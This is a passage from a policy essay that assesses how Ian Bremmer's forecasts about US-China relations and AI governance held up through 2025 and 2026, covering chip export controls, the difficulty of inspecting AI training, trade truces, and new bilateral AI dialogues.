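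Bremmer's fear of misuse supports talks with Beijing more than it supports slowing down, because governments can try to keep dangerous tools from terrorists while AI development continues at full speed. The case for slowing down depends more on the fear that developers will lose control of their own systems, or that nobody will have time to build defences. It also faces the problem that a rival might carry on. The Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) addressed that problem in September. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, discussed it with Bremmer in November. In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), Buchanan called for stronger regulation and explained why the race with China makes it harder to slow down.

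### Cheating, inspection and the Geneva talks

Some American hawks think Beijing wants an agreement for the wrong reasons. NIPP (2026), a Virginia think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, argued in July that China prefers international arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat", while the rule of law would generally make the United States and its allies comply. NIPP also points to China's military spending and its planning for an invasion of Taiwan. These are good reasons to call China hostile, but Bremmer already assumes that it is. He argues that cooperation needs only a shared interest, which is true when cheating would hurt the cheater. His argument does not cover a secret training programme that could bring a military advantage, for which the two sides would need inspection.

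Inspection would be difficult. Under the 1972 arms treaty, Washington and Moscow could count each other's missile silos by satellite. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed, which neither country's companies or armed forces would willingly show to a rival. Inspectors would also need to know where all the chips are, and American investigators are still pursuing smugglers who remove the labels from Nvidia chips. Using a neutral third party, as Bremmer and Suleyman suggest, might ease the fear of spying but would not reveal hidden data centres.

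The first formal US-China talks on AI give another reason for doubt. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, after Washington had said that its technology restrictions were not negotiable. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about the restrictions, and the Biden administration never held a second round. Critics fear that Beijing will use any safety talks to seek relief from the chip controls. Bremmer's anger over the H20 suggests that he would oppose such a trade, but refusing it leaves Washington with less to offer.

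Other supporters of talks have responded by proposing narrower ones. Writers at Brookings prefer a modest technical exchange to an arms-control deal, and writers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace would confine the talks to extreme risks. Specialists could compare methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen without inspecting each other's data centres, and they would have no authority to bargain over chips. Bremmer's 2026 proposals are closer to these than to the global institutions he wanted in 2023, although he still thinks oversight must eventually extend beyond Washington and its allies. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue, which could be modest or ambitious.

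### Can Washington deny China chips and still expect its help?

The Cold War suggests that a country can restrict a rival's access to technology and still reach agreements with it, up to a point. From 1949 the United States and its allies used joint export controls, known as CoCom, to keep advanced computers and other technology from the Soviet bloc. They kept these controls in place through every major nuclear treaty of the period. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though Biden's chip controls were in force. He tightened them again a few weeks later. But the promise required little of either leader, and neither could check that the other was keeping it.

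China's reluctance to buy the H200 also makes it less likely that Beijing would enter safety talks mainly to get Nvidia's chips. Beijing might still ask for the equipment to make its own chips, and granting that would be a much larger concession.

Chip controls hinder the kind of monitoring Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind. Nvidia's legal sales to China leave a record of how many chips it shipped and to whom, but smuggled chips and those Huawei makes in China leave no such record. The longer the controls push Chinese companies towards those sources, the less the United States will know about the computing power it would want to count.

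A joint limit on training would be harder still to combine with chip controls. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a freeze left neither side far behind. China is short of advanced chips, and a freeze on computing power would make the shortage permanent. Beijing would probably ask to catch up first, which Washington maintains the controls to prevent. Bremmer can consistently support the controls while asking China for warnings and for safeguards on open-weight models, but it is much harder to see how the United States could keep them and also get China to slow down.

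## How have his expectations of US-China relations on AI held up?

Bremmer expected US-China relations to break down in 2025, and they did, but only for a few months. He expected 2026 to be calmer, and so far it has been. His predictions about AI are harder to judge because several concern restrictions that officials or legislators have proposed but not adopted.

Many of his forecasts are easy to date because they appear in *Top Risks*, the list he and Kupchan publish every January. GZERO Media reviews the list at the end of each year.

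### The breakdown of 2025

Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025) came out on 6 January, two weeks before Trump returned to office. It ranked "US-China breakdown" third, five places above "AI unbound". Bremmer and Kupchan expected an "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two economies would separate without either government controlling the process. The chapter on this risk, Eurasia Group's *US-China breakdown* (2025), forecast that American tariffs on some Chinese products would quickly reach 50 to 60 percent or more, and that the average rate on all Chinese imports would roughly double, to around 25 percent by the end of the year.

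Bremmer explained his reasoning that month in a column for Project Syndicate, *Trump Will Put the US and China Back on a Collision Course* (2025), which the Taipei Times (2025) reprinted. He called technology policy the most sensitive subject between the two countries. He expected Trump's security team to extend export controls to more industries and to add Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. He thought China would hit back harder than in Trump's first term, because its leaders feared that the public would see concessions as a national humiliation. He saw two "wildcards" that might help. Trump could build a better personal relationship with Xi, and Elon Musk, who had business interests in China, could act as a go-between. But he thought the forces pushing the countries apart were much stronger.

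The success of DeepSeek's R1 model made him more confident of this. In a video of 30 January, *DeepSeek puts US-China relations on edge*, Bremmer (2025) said people now worried that the Chinese were "a lot closer to the Americans" in AI. He put China "way ahead in data" and the United States ahead in computing power, and expected much tougher competition. Some people thought Trump would make a deal with Beijing to avoid imposing tariffs. "I don't think that's going to happen," Bremmer said, because Washington would try much harder to contain China in advanced technology. In a newsletter a little later, Bremmer (2025) said he understood the optimism, since Colombia, Panama, Canada and Mexico had all just given Trump something he wanted, but he still expected trouble with China.

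Until the spring, Bremmer's forecast seemed, if anything, too cautious. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent in April, far above what he had predicted. Then Beijing restricted its mineral exports, and Trump retreated. The two sides clashed again in the autumn, when Washington extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed firms and Beijing announced new limits on minerals. Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs but quickly backed down.

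By then Bremmer had changed his forecast. GZERO Media quotes him as saying, shortly before Trump and Xi met, that "this relationship is tense, but not heading for a blow-up." He was right this time. On 30 October 2025, the two presidents agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its newest mineral restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries and cut some tariffs. *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025), from the German Marshall Fund think tank, called the result a fragile trade truce rather than a reset. It also noted that Trump had said the day before the meeting he would talk to Xi about selling China a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H20.

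Events contradicted both Bremmer's January forecast that there would be no deal and his reason for it, that Washington would contain China more tightly. Washington instead ended the year by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. His column's narrower claim, that there was no foundation for an agreement that would strengthen relations more broadly, has held up better. The Busan truce suspended measures without settling the disputes behind them.

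GZERO Media belongs to Eurasia Group, but its *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* still called the US-China breakdown the report's "least accurate prediction". The summary of Bremmer's own video review in GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025) is a little gentler, saying that relations broke down sharply but much more briefly than he had expected.

Trump was more aggressive than Bremmer and Kupchan expected, and relations still recovered. After Busan, he put the average tariff on Chinese goods at 47 percent, nearly twice what they had predicted. They underestimated China's ability to make him stop. Bremmer's January column mentioned that Beijing had restricted minerals before and might do so again, but he treated this as one more step in an escalating conflict, when in practice it ended the escalation.

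The staff review was less convincing on "AI unbound", the forecast that governments would regulate AI lightly and fail to cooperate on its risks. Staff called it perhaps "a bit early", because China had forced Trump to allow chip exports and the Communist Party could manage any political disruption from AI. Neither reason has much to do with regulation or cooperation. The forecast was one of the better ones in the report. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its own AI law.

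### Why he expected 2026 to be calm

A year later, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) no longer listed war or economic rupture between the two countries among its risks, and it described imminent conflict between them as "a red herring". In the full text, Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) predicted "at least a year of relative stability" and gave three reasons. Both governments had learned that a tariff war meant empty shelves in the United States and unemployment in China. Both also needed time, Beijing to build its own technology and Washington to find other sources of critical minerals. They also thought Trump cared more about commercial gains than about strategic competition. This third reason resembled the first of the two wildcards Bremmer had discounted the year before.

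They expected disputes over technology and minerals to flare up during the year and the two leaders to step in to settle them. This has largely come true. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and no dispute brought back the near-embargo of early 2025. The November rule on renting American chips abroad was the kind of flare-up predicted, and it did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen.

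Both sides' need for time is an odd basis for stability, because each is using that time to become less dependent on the other. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* calls the present balance "mutually assured supply chain disruption", a reference to the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The balance ends if one side removes its main weaknesses first. According to the Asia Society, Chinese leaders are increasingly confident that they can end American control of advanced semiconductors within several years. Bremmer's forecast was for 2026, and the same reasoning gives no grounds for expecting stability in 2030.

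Bremmer and Kupchan described the contrast he had drawn in October 2025 on AI as two bets. The United States was betting that whoever built the best models and reached artificial general intelligence first would win. China was betting that intelligence would become a commodity, valuable only to a country that could power it and use it on a large scale. Here they thought China had a great advantage. It generated 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of new capacity, compared with 51 in the United States. They wrote that "in 2026, we'll start to see who was right."

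That question is still open. American companies have kept their lead in the strongest models, as the first bet requires, and cheaper Chinese models have found many customers, as the second requires. Both trends can continue for years.

The 2026 report was further off about which dangers of AI would worry governments. In its AI chapter, "AI eats its users", Bremmer and Kupchan warned that companies would use advertising, erotica and manipulative chatbots to earn back their investment. They praised Beijing for restricting such products, and wrote that "the threat is not superhuman machines" but the decline of people's ability to think and form relationships. Eight months later, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of a catastrophe for humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next Trump-Xi meeting. By then Bremmer had come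 to favour slowing AI down.

### The May summit in Beijing

Trump flew to Beijing in May, six weeks late because of the war with Iran. In *What to watch for at the Trump-Xi summit*, published the day Trump landed, Bremmer (2026) predicted a meeting "heavy on atmospherics and light on substance". He expected Chinese purchases of American crops, energy and Boeing aircraft, a new Board of Trade to formalize existing talks, and small tariff changes. He thought the leaders would put off the harder disputes, over rare earths, technology export controls and investment, until a more substantial summit in September, when the Busan truce would be close to expiring and Trump would want a success before the midterm elections.

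His main worry was Taiwan. American presidents have long said they do not support the island's independence. Bremmer feared that Xi might persuade Trump, alone and without notes, to say he opposed it, which would have shaken every American ally in the region. He thought this unlikely, but said no one around Trump could rule it out.

The summit went much as he had predicted. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the meeting "motion without movement" and listed farm purchases, Boeing jets and new boards of trade and investment as the main results (FDD, 2026). Trump and Xi largely avoided escalation over Taiwan. Two days after his column, Bremmer said the lack of concrete results might be good news, since a politically weakened Trump could have made large concessions (GZERO Media, 2026).

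This forecast was accurate but not very difficult. Officials had prepared the agenda for months, and Bremmer himself presented the September timetable as "what everyone expects". He deserves more credit for his closing warning: "Don't mistake tactical stability for trust." He thought the two countries would keep racing to remove the dependencies that gave the other leverage, even while their presidents shook hands.

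Bremmer's May column previewing the Beijing summit did not mention AI, though the Americans arrived with a proposal for a dialogue on AI safety. ChinaTalk called the proposal their only real leverage at an otherwise empty summit and, like Bremmer, thought Xi was saving his concessions for September. The September summit did take place, with AI at the top of its agenda.

### AI as the "dangerous wildcard"

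Bremmer's emphasis later changed. In a video of 10 August, which GZERO Media (2026) summarizes, he warned that the calm might be ending because AI and semiconductors were moving faster than diplomacy. He said the likelihood of more decoupling "is going up and up and up."

He developed the argument in a September 2026 column for Project Syndicate. He wrote that mutual leverage was holding the truce together and that AI was the "dangerous wildcard". His wildcards in January 2025 had been people who might prevent a breakdown, but he now saw AI as a possible cause of one. He predicted that Washington would limit Chinese access to American AI models, limit American use of Chinese open-weight models, and press other countries to choose American AI.

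There is good reason to think AI could upset the balance between the US and China, which has survived quarrels over minerals and chips. A government that stops shipping minerals can start again when it gets what it wants, and the other side can see roughly how much it stands to lose. But China cannot withdraw an open-weight model that an American company has already downloaded, so the model gives Beijing little to threaten with. Neither side can be sure how advanced the other's unreleased models are. A sudden advance might convince one government that the old balance no longer protected it.

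The first prediction, about access to American models, is undecided. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China under their own policies, partly because a rival can train its model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025. A government limit would make such refusals compulsory for every American developer. The November chip rule does not do this, because it does not cover Chinese companies' queries to American models.

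On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licences for other open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

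Under the draft's exemptions, foreign companies would not lose the Chinese models they already use. The draft could matter more for future models if Beijing decides that the best ones are too valuable or too dangerous to share. ChinaTalk noted in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that the draft already requires exporters of the listed technologies to register in advance until the final list takes effect. Bremmer had predicted restrictions by Washington, so the draft does not confirm any of his three predictions, but it fits his broader expectation of more decoupling.

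His second prediction has come closer to coming true. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that both start-ups and large American companies were adopting these models, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

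Two committee chairs cannot impose these recommendations by themselves. Even if Congress or the administration adopted them in full, Airbnb could presumably keep using a Chinese model to answer its customers, as long as it didn't use the model for federal work. Bremmer was also predicting the growth of restrictions that already existed, since Texas and several federal agencies had barred DeepSeek's app from official devices early in 2025. A general ban on private use would go much further and be hard to enforce, because a company can download a model, retrain it and rename it.

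The third prediction was correct, but it was already coming true by September. In July 2025 Trump had ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. A month before the column, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), Bremmer was already asking whether Washington should be pushing countries to choose. He had made a similar prediction much earlier, in his DeepSeek video of January 2025, when he said the American government would use its "firepower" with other countries. That part of the forecast has held up well.

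### Talks and confrontation in the same autumn

Bremmer returned to the subject on 28 September. According to the short description in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), he explained why the United States and China "appear to be heading toward confrontation instead of cooperation on AI".

That same month, the two governments took their most concrete step towards cooperation since the Geneva talks of 2024. After Trump and Xi's September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The incident channel is close to what Bremmer called for in July, when he wanted governments to warn one another about threats. If an AI agent broke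 into a hospital network in Shanghai from a server in Virginia, officials would know whom to call, and Chinese officials might be slower to assume that the American government had ordered the attack. But the channel helps only if both sides use it, and during the spy-balloon crisis of February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account, cited by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement contained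 this agreement.

Biden and Xi's 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower than Bessent's version, which would cover drones, targeting software and much else. But it was firmer, because both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting and could quote it to each other. A Chinese official could deny having agreed to Bessent's version.

Bremmer's September forecast of confrontation is therefore undecided. The restrictions that autumn mostly support it, and the November chip rule is already in force, unlike the Chinese draft and the House chairs' recommendations. The dialogue and the incident channel count against it, but their value depends on how officials use them. One modest test is whether the talks reach a second round, which the Geneva talks never did.
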